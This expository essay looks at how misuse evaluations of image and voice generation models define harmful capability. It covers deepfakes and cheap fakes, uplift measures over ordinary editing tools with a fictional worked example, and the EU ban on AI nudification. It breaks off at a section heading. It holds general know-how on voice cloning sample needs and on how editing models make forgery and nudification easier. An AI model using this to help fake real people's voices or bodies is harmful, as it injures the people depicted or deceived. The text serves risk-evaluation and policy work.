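# How misuse evaluations of image and voice generation models define harmful capability

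## The models, the fakes and the harms in question

Image generation models are machine-learning systems that produce pictures on instruction, and voice generation models do the same for speech. People use them for illustration, advertising and narration, but some also use them to fake a politician's words, a stranger's nude body or a relative's voice on the telephone. A misuse evaluation tests how far a given model would help with such fakes. Its designers must decide at what point the model's ability counts as harmful, and the answer depends a good deal on the harm. A caller who poses as a man's daughter gets nothing if the man doubts the voice, but a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl can hurt her badly even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so its quality may hardly matter.

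### How people make the pictures and voices

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description alone. Google's *Image generation with Gemini*, a guide for software developers, describes a conversational process in which a person looks at the result, asks for a change, and repeats this until the picture looks right.

Model editing means changing an existing photograph by instructing a generative model. The user uploads the photograph and describes the change, such as a dent in a car door. The model can also combine several photographs into one new scene. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026), a test of whether a general editing model can repair degraded pictures, explains that such models make every edit by generating a new picture guided by the old one, whereas older restoration software ran a process built for one task. This is why a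 single model can take almost any request in plain language, and probably also why it can alter parts of a photograph that nobody wanted to change. Developers are working on this problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes edits that change the setting or style of an image and keep more of its details.

Voice cloning is the synthesis of new speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a guide from a company that sells the service, describes how the software learns patterns such as timbre, cadence and accent and then applies them to new text. With ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, a customer uploads a recording, names the voice, confirms having the right and the consent to clone it, and starts using it. The recording must be at least ten seconds long, and one to two minutes is recommended. A clean recording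 matters more than a long one, and more than three minutes of audio can make the clone worse. The quick method may not work for unusual accents. For those, ElevenLabs offers a slower method that trains a dedicated model on half an hour to three hours of speech, which usually takes three to six hours.

People can clone voices without using a company's website. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe a voice cloner that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*. They have released its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, for anyone to download.

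### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video of a person or event that a machine-learning model has made or altered so that it appears real. The first widely known examples were amateur face-swap videos, which a library entry for *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* dates to November 2017. That 2019 study, by Paris and Donovan for the research institute Data & Society, still applied the word only to video. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, uses it more broadly in *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), to cover video, images and audio that someone deliberately created to look real.

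Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for deceptive media that people make without a generative model, using simple software or none at all. People might edit an image in Photoshop, use a lookalike, change the speed of footage, or caption genuine footage of one event as another. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* describes a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which somebody slowed down in August 2020 so that she seemed drunk. The entry also cites a report by the broadcaster NPR that deepfakes were mostly absent from that year's presidential election because cheap fakes worked well enough.

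For example, someone who wants to show a riot that never happened can have a model generate a burning street, which is a deepfake, or can recaption a real photograph of a riot abroad, which is a cheap fake. A cloned voice of a mayor offering a bribe is also a deepfake. An editor who cuts "I took" and "the money" out of a genuine interview and joins them has made a cheap fake, and so has a mimic who records the same words. Cropping, captioning, splicing, mimicry and retouching by hand are all ordinary editing tools, meaning anything a person could use without the model.

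The word "realism" can mislead. The photograph with the false caption is realistic because it is real, so a harm can depend on realism even when no generative model contributed to it.

### From a harm to a score

A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which an evaluator or a law treats a model as able to cause a given harm. The idea comes from work on dangers much graver than fake pictures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal about who should have access to powerful AI, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which capability thresholds trigger stronger controls.

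*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version. Evaluators first specify who would do the harm, what the model would contribute and how much damage would follow. They place the threshold at the level where access to the model would "significantly enhance an actor's ability" to do that harm, relative to existing tools. Usually they cannot let anyone carry out the harm, so they choose proxy tasks, from multiple-choice questions to trials in which people attempt a difficult job with the model's help. They then set the score at which a model needs special safeguards. Because developers cannot run the tests continuously, they also set a warning level somewhat below the true threshold.

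Suppose the harm is a scam call in a relative's voice. Evaluators could clone volunteers' voices from a minute of audio, play the clones over the phone to the volunteers' parents, mixed with genuine recordings, and require safeguards once the parents accept half of the clones. Acceptance by a parent would be the harm criterion, the test an output must pass to count as usable for the harm. Every choice in this hypothetical design is open to dispute. Half may be too high a threshold, since a scammer who can place a thousand calls might need only one in fifty to succeed. Parents who know they are in an experiment are also listening for a trick. Shah and colleagues report a similar problem with biological weapons, where a threshold may depend on whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur and somebody has to decide what that means.

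A proxy can also go wrong because it is easy to compute. Developers of voice models often report speaker similarity, a score from 0 to 100 that software assigns by comparing a clone with a recording of the real speaker. Clark and colleagues report an average of 81.2 for their small model across 55 sets of recordings. A second genuine recording of the same speaker scores 73.8, so by this measure the clone resembles the speaker more closely than the speaker's own voice does. The team used the same scoring software in the last stage of training, but that explains little of the gap, since the model already scored 79.8 before that stage. On rougher recordings from everyday settings, the real voices score slightly higher than the clones, at 79.3 against 77.3.

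The similarity score is a poor measure of whether a fake voice would fool a relative on the telephone, who doesn't calculate similarity this way. Speaker-verification software, which some organisations use to check callers' identities, does something close to this calculation. The score is therefore a much more direct measure of whether a fake would fool that software, at least if the software has no separate check for synthetic speech.

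A capability test measures what a model can produce when its safeguards do not interfere, while a safeguard test measures how often a deployed system refuses or blocks a prohibited request. Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards, and red teaming, in which testers attack the protected system, to find out whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, likewise pairs each capability threshold with safeguards and sets a separate threshold for how well those safeguards must work.

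Good results on a safeguard test do not show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to draw out forbidden images. In the sexual category, 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image got through for 0.52%. These figures measure the protected system, not how lifelike the bare model's images would be or whether the images that got through would have fooled or humiliated anyone. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's heightened realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, but the capability thresholds it tested the model against concern biology and cyberattacks.

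Safeguards also depend on where the model runs. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a scheme in which the speaker must read a newly written sentence of consent aloud before cloning begins, which would stop someone who has only an old voicemail. This protects people as long as the cloner runs on a service that enforces the scheme. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that models on a user's own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model can do therefore have to test it with the safeguards off, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

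Evaluators of image and voice models can use this procedure but not its thresholds, because Shah and colleagues consider only incidents consequential enough to harm humanity significantly, and a forged receipt falls far short of that. Testing image and voice models is easier in one respect, since evaluators can make an actual fake and show it to consenting people, whereas nobody can ethically build a pathogen to see whether a model helps. Sexual images of real people are an exception.

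### Four things a fake can be for

Regulators tend to sort harmful deepfakes by topic. Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) uses the three groups in its title, and a trade-press account, Advanced Television's *Research*, gives examples: false depictions of someone in sexual activity, fake adverts and romance scams, and falsehoods about elections. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international assessment of AI risks, also lists blackmail, extortion and defamation. It is more useful for evaluators to ask what a fake has to achieve, because that determines the criterion for harm. In most cases, it has to deceive an audience, impersonate someone, pass as evidence or degrade a person.

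To deceive an audience about an event, such as a minister taking a bribe or a bridge collapsing, a fake has to convince enough people for long enough. Many viewers will see it for a few seconds on a small screen and never examine it, but others, including journalists, may check it frame by frame. The criterion for harmful capability therefore depends on whom the faker needs to convince and for how long. Simple editing without a generative model can also be effective, as the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi showed.

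An impersonator has to fool only one victim or one identity check, but that is usually harder. The victim may know the voice well and may ask a question, which a spliced recording cannot answer. A human mimic could answer, but few people can imitate a stranger's son. Voice cloning therefore seems to add to what scammers can do, although a caller sobbing on a bad line may not need to sound much like the person. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another voice cloner, lists impersonation and attempts to spoof speaker verification among the system's possible misuses.

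False evidence has to convince someone whose job is to check it, such as an insurer looking at a photograph of a dented door, an accounts clerk with a restaurant receipt, or a landlord with a payslip. Small print matters in these cases, and image models have become better at producing it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presented reliable text inside pictures as a new strength, and by April 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) claimed that the model could produce dense text. *VDE Bench* (2026) measures how well editing models modify images of documents, a capability that is useful for office work and also covers most of what a forger does. A forger particularly needs to change one figure without altering anything around it. A patient person can do this by hand in Photoshop, so the model may mainly save time and reduce the skill required.

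A fake can degrade a person, sexually or otherwise, without anyone believing it, as long as the person is recognisable. Sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent, are called non-consensual intimate imagery. One way to produce them is nudification, which alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. Classmates who share such a picture may know that it is fake. Belief does matter if a blackmailer threatens to send the same picture to an employer as genuine, so one file can fall under two harm criteria. Solaiman and colleagues attribute part of the danger to the interface: people have built simple deepfake applications on top of image models, and others, including minors, have used them to make intimate images of real people, some of whom were also minors.

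A reasonable first guess is that impersonation and false evidence require realism, that degradation often needs only a quick edit, and that deceiving an audience requires only that people believe the claim, which they may do when a genuine photograph has a false caption. Any part of this guess could be wrong, and the choice of test depends on it. An evaluator who measures only realism would clear a model whose pictures convince nobody, even if a fourteen-year-old could use it to make fake nudes of forty classmates in an afternoon. Legislators face the same choice when they decide whether a prohibited image has to look real.

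When a crude edit is enough to cause harm, a person could have done it without the model, so evaluators need to measure how much faster, easier or more frequent the model makes the harm. They call this difference uplift, meaning how much more harm-relevant output a person can produce with the model than with existing tools. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, says that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to creating harmful synthetic content at scale.

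## Ways to measure uplift over ordinary editing tools

Measuring uplift means deciding what to compare the model with and what to count. Published work on fake images and voices is often vague about both. Cloning a politician's voice shows that a model can do it, but a good mimic could do it too, so the demonstration alone doesn't show how much the model helps.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticized research on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They asked for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that these models add to what people already face from closed models and older technology. For example, an open language model that repeats Wikipedia's facts about a pathogen adds very little risk.

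Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that open models make things worse, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against these steps. Only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered all six. As a baseline, it found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. The danger described in the other six studies may still be real, but Kapoor and colleagues say these studies don't contain enough evidence on their own to show that open models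 increase it.

For voice-cloning scams, they scored *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* by Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019). They found that it identified the threat and stated its assumptions clearly, but covered the other four steps only in part. It mentioned the defences that voice-cloning companies had put in place but included little on whether they worked, and it hardly compared cloning with other technologies that could serve the same scam. This description is reasonable, but the test is slightly unfair because Ovadya and Whittlestone were writing about how researchers should publish their work and were not trying to estimate a risk. One paper from 2019 is also a small sample of the writing on voice cloning.

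For non-consensual intimate imagery, Kapoor and colleagues scored a study that found tens of millions of visitors to sites offering such images and linked the growth to open models. The study did not compare these models with Photoshop, so Kapoor and colleagues sketched a comparison themselves. People have long used Photoshop to make such pictures, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler machine learning. With open image models, a user can train a model further on pictures of a specific person, and once somebody shares the result, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable, for reasons that do not depend on the new pictures looking more realistic than good Photoshop work.

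### From a working model to sustained misuse

A model can change the amount of harm at several points on the path from the laboratory to the victim, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the path to harm and illustrate with voice cloning. The path begins with awareness, because scammers have to know that cloning exists and believe that it would help them. A junior gang member may also have to persuade his boss that it is worth the money.

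The next stage is deployment, for which the gang needs somebody who can run the software, a way around any consent check or watermark, and a use for the cloned voice in its existing operations. Telephone scammers already had routines that a cloned voice could fit into, and in the United States they could easily fake a caller's number so that the call seemed to come from a family member. The last stage is sustained use, which depends on whether the scam makes money and whether the scammers can tell that it does.

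Realism explains only some of the movement along this path. Researchers could generate fairly convincing faces well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. People who ran fake accounts could then get portraits that a reverse image search could not trace to a real person. A test of how lifelike the faces were could have given the same score before and after the websites opened. By contrast, Face2Face, which changes a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that once a tool is easy to get and profitable to misuse, it is much harder to deal with than it was earlier.

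### Attempts, passes and harm

To turn this into measurements, an evaluator can split the harm that one person does in an hour into three factors:

harm per hour = N × p × h

Here N is the number of attempts per hour, p is the share of attempts that meet the harm criterion, and h is the average harm from each attempt that meets it. Realism mainly raises p, because a parent is more likely to believe a more lifelike voice. It can also raise h, for instance if a convincing nude picture gets a teacher fired while a clumsy one only embarrasses her. Cheap editing mainly raises N.

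In computer security, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They compare these factors with and without AI, calling the ratio of success probabilities "efficacy uplift" and the ratio of total attempts "volume uplift". The AI systems of autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios, and no single factor was responsible in all seven. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks bring more risk of detection.

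That finding probably doesn't carry over to image editing when another attempt takes seconds and nobody is watching. It is also tentative, because most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. In the one scenario where human experts also gave estimates, they expected much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

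Murray and colleagues count the number of attackers separately. The formula above omits this number because it describes one person. But if a tool is so simple that teenagers who would never have learned Photoshop start using it, total harm can rise steeply even if each of them makes only one picture.

The formula can also mislead if N counts files instead of attempts at the harm. A scammer with software that clones two hundred voices an hour can still hold only one conversation at a time. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about disinformation, where maintaining accounts and evading moderators probably takes more effort than writing the posts. The value of h can also vary. The fiftieth fake of one girl probably adds less harm than the first, while a fake of another girl creates a new victim.

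### Five measures

Five measures follow from this, and they can disagree.

To calculate the pass-rate difference, evaluators give people the same amount of time with ordinary tools or with the model, then subtract the share of outputs that meet the harm criterion with ordinary tools from the share that meet it with the model. The effort ratio holds quality fixed instead of effort. It is the time or money people need to meet the harm criterion with ordinary tools, divided by what they need with the model. This ratio can't be calculated if nobody can meet the criterion with ordinary tools, for example when a fake voice has to answer questions and the ordinary method is to splice a recording.

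The novice success share is the proportion of untrained people who produce at least one passing output within a time limit. Passing outputs per hour is N × p, which evaluators can calculate for each tool and compare as a ratio. The difference in the victim's outcome is the only one of the five measures that captures h. It compares harms such as lost money, distress or weeks of missed school among people who are depicted in the fakes or deceived by them. This measure is the hardest to obtain because researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to be victims.

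Uplift ratios should be reported with their baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that makes one kind of fake a hundred times easier to produce does little damage if almost nobody wants to make that fake.

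### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional. In the first case, a scammer needs a voice that a relative will accept on the telephone. He makes three attempts an hour with or without the model, because the calls take up most of the time. With splicing and mimicry, 2% of his attempts pass, compared with 72% with a voice cloner. In the second case, a teenager wants a humiliating composite of a classmate that is recognisable but doesn't need to fool anyone. She makes 1.5 an hour by hand, of which 60% are good enough. With an editing model she makes 60 an hour, and 96% are good enough. The table adds an expert editor, who works by hand as slowly as the teenager but whose composites are good enough as often as those made with the model.

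| Task and tool | Attempts per hour (N) | Share that pass (p) | Passing outputs per hour (N × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative's voice, ordinary tools | 3 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Relative's voice, with the model | 3 | 72% | 2.16 |
| Composite, novice by hand | 1.5 | 60% | 0.9 |
| Composite, expert by hand | 1.5 | 96% | 1.44 |
| Composite, with the model | 60 | 96% | 57.6 |

The voice cloner looks far more dangerous when uplift is measured by the change in pass rate, which it raises by 70 percentage points, compared with 36 for the editing model on the composite. But the editing model increases the number of passing outputs per hour more, by a factor of 64 compared with 36 for the cloner. A developer who required safeguards whenever the pass rate rose by 50 points would therefore apply them only to the voice cloner, but would apply them only to the editing model if the threshold were a fiftyfold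 rise in output.

The model and the expert both pass 96% of the time, so the difference in pass rate is zero, but the model produces 40 times as many passing composites per hour. An evaluator who only tests whether a professional can match the model's pictures will miss this difference in output.

Murray and colleagues treat a gain as the product of several factors and measure each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its ratio. The editing model's 64-fold gain over the novice is the product of a 40-fold gain in attempts and a 1.6-fold gain in pass rate, so attempts account for about 89% of it and pass rate for 11%. For the cloned voice, pass rate accounts for the whole gain.

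If people start again after each failure, the effort ratio equals the ratio of passing outputs. The scammer needs nearly 17 hours to produce a passing voice by ordinary means and 28 minutes with the cloner. The composite takes 67 minutes by hand and about one minute with the model. A careful forger would keep improving one picture instead of starting again, and in that case the two ratios differ.

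The share of novices who succeed depends heavily on the deadline. In a hypothetical test where every novice has the same chance on every attempt, nobody finishes a composite by hand within five minutes, while practically everyone succeeds with the model. By hand, 60% succeed within 40 minutes and 94% within two hours, which shrinks the model's advantage to about six percentage points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example argument that an AI assistant's safeguards are good enough, treats the chance of success as a function of the time a person spends, with and without the assistant. Evaluators of image models could report the same kind of curve, which would show whether the model lets novices do something they could not do by hand or saves them time on something they could.

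Assuming that all novices are alike can hide important differences between them, however. A 2% pass rate for voices could mean that everyone succeeds once in fifty tries, or that one person in fifty is a gifted mimic who always succeeds while the rest never do. These are very different baselines for measuring a model's effect, but the average over attempts is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to record who made each attempt.

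### An experiment that separates realism from method

Fakes made by a model often differ from handmade ones in realism as well as method, so an experimenter who compared a lifelike deepfake with a crude Photoshop job would not know which difference mattered. To vary the two separately, the experimenter can prepare four versions of a harmless but embarrassing scene, such as a volunteer asleep at his desk among empty bottles: crude by hand, crude by model, lifelike by hand and lifelike by model. A separate panel first rates the pictures so that the experimenter can match the two crude versions for realism, and likewise the two lifelike ones. Each viewer then sees one picture at random and reports whether they believe the event happened, what they think of the man and whether they would share the picture.

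A factorial design tests every combination of realism (lifelike or crude) and method (model-made or handmade). The effect of realism is the difference in results between lifelike and crude pictures, averaged over both methods. The effect of method is the difference in results between model-made and handmade pictures, averaged over both levels of realism. Experimenters can do the same with voices, using a clone and a human mimic.

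If two pictures are perfectly matched, the method used to make them cannot change their effect on viewers who don't know which tool produced each one. If an experiment finds an effect of method, either the matching failed, say because the model left a sixth finger on one hand, or the viewers guessed the tool. To test the role of guessing, researchers can tell some viewers that a model made the picture, tell others that a person edited it, and tell the rest nothing. Viewers might well react to the label, perhaps by taking an AI picture less seriously, but that effect would come from their beliefs about the tool.

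An experiment on viewers cannot detect a cheap editing model's main contribution. A person who sees one crude composite sees the same picture whether its maker produced one that hour or sixty. When the outputs are the same, the tool changes the number of fakes (N) but not the effect of each one (h), so evaluators have to measure its contribution by studying how people make the fakes.

Measuring uplift calls for an experiment on the people who make the images. Researchers recruit novices and experienced editors, randomly assign each to ordinary tools or the model, and give them photographs of consenting volunteers and a written brief. They log every attempt and how long it took. Judges who don't know which tool was used then decide which outputs pass. This experiment yields four of the five measures, all except the victim's outcome. Evaluators of biological and cyber risks run similar trials,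 called human-uplift studies, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the web. For images, the natural comparison is with editing software and the hours it takes to use it.

For ethical reasons, evaluators need a substitute for tasks that produce sexual images, such as replacing a volunteer's coat with a clown suit, which requires much the same editing. The substitute is imperfect because a model trained without nude pictures may be excellent at changing clothes but poor at generating nude bodies.

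### "Just like Photoshop"

A popular objection is that image generators add nothing new because people could already make fakes in Photoshop. When Adobe added generative tools to Photoshop in May 2023, its executive Ely Greenfield answered worries about deepfakes with "We're already in that world", according to Axios' *Adobe's new Photoshop tools make fakery even easier*. Adobe argued that people who want to do harm with deepfakes already have the tools and the know-how. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* separates two versions of the objection. One is that fake photographs have been possible for decades, and the other is that people had the same fears about Photoshop and society survived.

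The first version is often true as a claim about p for a skilled editor. A good retoucher with a free day could already make many of the fakes that a model can make. The replies mostly address the other terms in the formula. In *you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*, Weatherbed describes the work of making someone look like a drug addict. The editor needs a computer and probably a subscription, which is $263.88 a year for Photoshop. He has to find pictures of drug paraphernalia lit from the same side and taken from the same angle as the original, then cut them out, blend the edges, correct the colours and paint in shadows. Her colleague Chris Welch got the same result with the "Reimagine" tool on a Google Pixel 9 phone. He tapped an area of the photograph and asked for a syringe, lines of crumbled chalk, some wine and rubber tubing, and the software matched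 the angles and even the texture of the rug.

Weatherbed, a technology journalist, gives a persuasive account of which steps are no longer needed, and it suggests the effort ratio and the novice success share as the measures to use. But one demonstration can't establish Weatherbed's conclusion that the barrier of skill and time has gone altogether. Nobody timed the manual version, counted failed attempts or asked strangers whether they believed the picture.

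How much an image generator adds to the number of fakes depends on what is being faked, because some fakes can be made quickly without one. PetaPixel compares a hundred people using image generators for one minute, who would produce a great many pictures, with a hundred talented digital artists starting from scratch, who would produce next to nothing. This is true, but starting from scratch is the slowest of the ordinary methods. In the same minute, a hundred people could put false captions on at least dozens of genuine photographs. Someone faking a riot that never happened can recaption a photograph of a real one. There is usually no suitable photograph for faking a named classmate in a humiliating pose, so the alternative is an evening in Photoshop, and the comparison with the hundred artists is reasonable.

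A crude Photoshop composite can humiliate someone without convincing anyone that it's real. Ordinary editing tools therefore set a higher baseline for humiliation than PetaPixel implies in saying that a bad Photoshop job "won't convince anyone of anything". Image generation models are still far faster.

Weatherbed responds to the claim that society survived Photoshop by pointing out that the program did do damage. Magazines slimmed their cover models without telling readers, as British *GQ* did to Kate Winslet in 2003, and retouching spread standards of beauty that nobody could meet. This answers the claim, but it doesn't show how much worse a generative model would be.

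N × p × h leaves out one effect. Both articles raise the concern that when fakes are common, people stop trusting genuine photographs. That suspicion would lower p for fakers, which is good, but it would also let guilty people dismiss real evidence. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention allegations of faked video used to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. This harm can occur without any fake, so counting the fakes that pass does not measure it.

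### When the baseline moves

Another problem with using Photoshop as a baseline is that it keeps changing. In April 2022, when OpenAI announced its image model DALL-E 2, Fortune (2022) described editing by text as an alternative to traditional Photoshop skills. In May 2023, Adobe added "generative fill", which adds or removes objects on a typed instruction, to a test version of Photoshop. In March 2026, Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) presented an assistant that edits a photograph when the user describes the change. A model judged "no better than Photoshop" may therefore now have been compared with another generative model rather than with skilled manual editing.

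For this reason, ordinary editing tools should mean Photoshop with its generative features switched off, along with techniques such as captioning and splicing. Some features are borderline. Automatic object selection and background removal, which Weatherbed mentions, rely on AI and save a manual editor time but generate no new content. An evaluator could allow or exclude them, as long as the choice is recorded and applied to every model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' study, recommends first estimating every quantity for a world without language models, using historical rates and incident reports, and only then adding the models. The historical record of handmade fakes is probably patchy, which is a reason to run the manual half of the experiment while people who can edit by hand are still easy to find.

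Developers often use a baseline other than ordinary editing tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. For images and voices, 2023 is too late for a pre-AI baseline, because Photoshop already had generative fill by the middle of that year.

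With a post-AI baseline, small gains can add up to a very large one. Suppose the editing model in the worked example was the sixth in a line, and each model doubled the output of the one before. Output would rise 64-fold, from 0.9 to 57.6 composites per hour, yet each developer could truthfully report only a doubling. Similarly, the voice cloner could have gone from 2% to 72% in seven ten-point steps without triggering a rule that required safeguards after a 20-point gain. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) described a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that it is hard to say where the dangerous part begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which shifting baselines let the total risk grow undetected.

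Some developers also compare themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond rival models. At that date, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. The same reasoning would apply to fake pictures. If an unprotected nudification model is already on thousands of laptops, a developer who blocks the same request prevents fewer fakes than its own model's raw capability would suggest.

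Williams and colleagues accept that this has some intuitive appeal but raise several objections. A company can seldom verify how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. Total risk can also grow with the number of users. For nudification it surely would, since a boy who would never install software from an obscure forum might well use an app that is already on his phone. They also suggest that no airline regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

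A post-AI comparison is still useful because a developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what that decision would change. In the fictional series, the sixth editing model has an uplift of 64 over handwork and 2 over the fifth model. If its developer withheld it, people could still make 28.8 composites an hour with the fifth.

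## How laws define harmful output and a harmful system

Legislators have had to settle some questions that evaluators can leave open, such as whether a fake nude must look real before the law applies to it. The most detailed answer is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added to the Act a ban on certain AI systems that produce sexual fakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) trace the ban to the sexualised pictures that people made with the chatbot Grok the winter before.

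The regulation's articles are the binding rules, while its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front, explain what the legislators meant. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but cannot use them to override it. Most of EU law's guidance on realism is in Recital 12.

### What counts as a sexual fake

The ban consists of two new points, (ba) and (bb), in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their official wording. Under point (ba), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that creates or alters realistic pictures, recordings or similar material showing the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has consented. Point (bb) sets a similar ban for child sexual abuse material. Paragraph 1a, also new, narrows both points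 considerably.

Recital 12 explains "realistic" as showing the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The setting doesn't have to be credible, and the body doesn't have to match the person's own. A lifelike nude of a politician riding a dragon therefore counts, even if her build is wrong, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not.

Point (ba) requires a lifelike body and an identifiable person, but it doesn't require that anyone be deceived. A lifelike nude of a classmate would still fall under it with "AI fake" written across the image. In the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen explains that being transparent about such content is "not nearly enough".

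It is less clear whether a crude composite counts, such as an image in which a model has put a classmate's face on a nude body, with clashing skin tones and a neck that is too wide. The recital contrasts realistic depictions with cartoons and impossible bodies. A bad composite is neither a cartoon nor an impossible body, which suggests a fairly low bar. But "credible" has to exclude something, and it might exclude a picture so badly edited that everyone laughs at it. Reading "physically impossible" literally would make a fake lawful if the model mistakenly added a sixth finger, which the legislators can hardly have meant.

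The listed intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Realistic pictures of a partly undressed person fall outside point (ba) if they reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) mentions AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which would fall outside the ban if the lingerie covered the listed parts. Soares also reports an objection from Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, that some Muslim women may experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation of privacy. The ban does not cover such pictures, or degrading pictures with no sexual content, such as one of a man asleep among empty bottles.

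The ban covers very little of the voice model misuse that people usually worry about. It does not cover a scam in which a cloned voice asks a grandmother for money, because the audio is not sexual. Point (ba) does cover realistic audio of a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, which presumably includes a faked recording of sex that uses a cloned voice. It is less clear whether the point covers a cloned voice reading an explicit story aloud, since the speaker is only talking.

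### Identity and consent

The person in the picture must be identifiable. According to Soares, "identifiable" has the same meaning as in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, so a name, location, online identifier or other distinguishing characteristic can be enough without a face. Point (ba) doesn't cover a nude of somebody who doesn't exist. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital-rights advocate whom Soares quotes, argues that the requirement makes protection and enforcement harder for victims.

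The identity test changes which abilities matter to an evaluator. Under point (ba), a text-to-image model that generates high-quality nudes of unidentifiable people may be less of a problem than a mediocre editing model that keeps the face in an uploaded photograph recognisable. A score for general image quality would rank the two models in the opposite order.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not agreed to an image model putting her in a sex scene. Providers of systems meant for intimate material, such as a service that makes erotic pictures of its own paying customers, need a way to collect and demonstrate consent. Semenzin wants the burden of proof to fall on whoever makes or shares a picture, so that victims don't have to prove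 they never agreed.

Whether a file is lawful can depend on whether the person depicted consented, which an evaluator cannot determine from the file itself. Recital 12 also allows some medical uses, including in emergencies when the patient cannot consent. An evaluator can test whether a system produces a realistic nude of an identifiable person, but has to examine the service around the model to learn whether that person consented.

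### Edits to a picture that is already intimate

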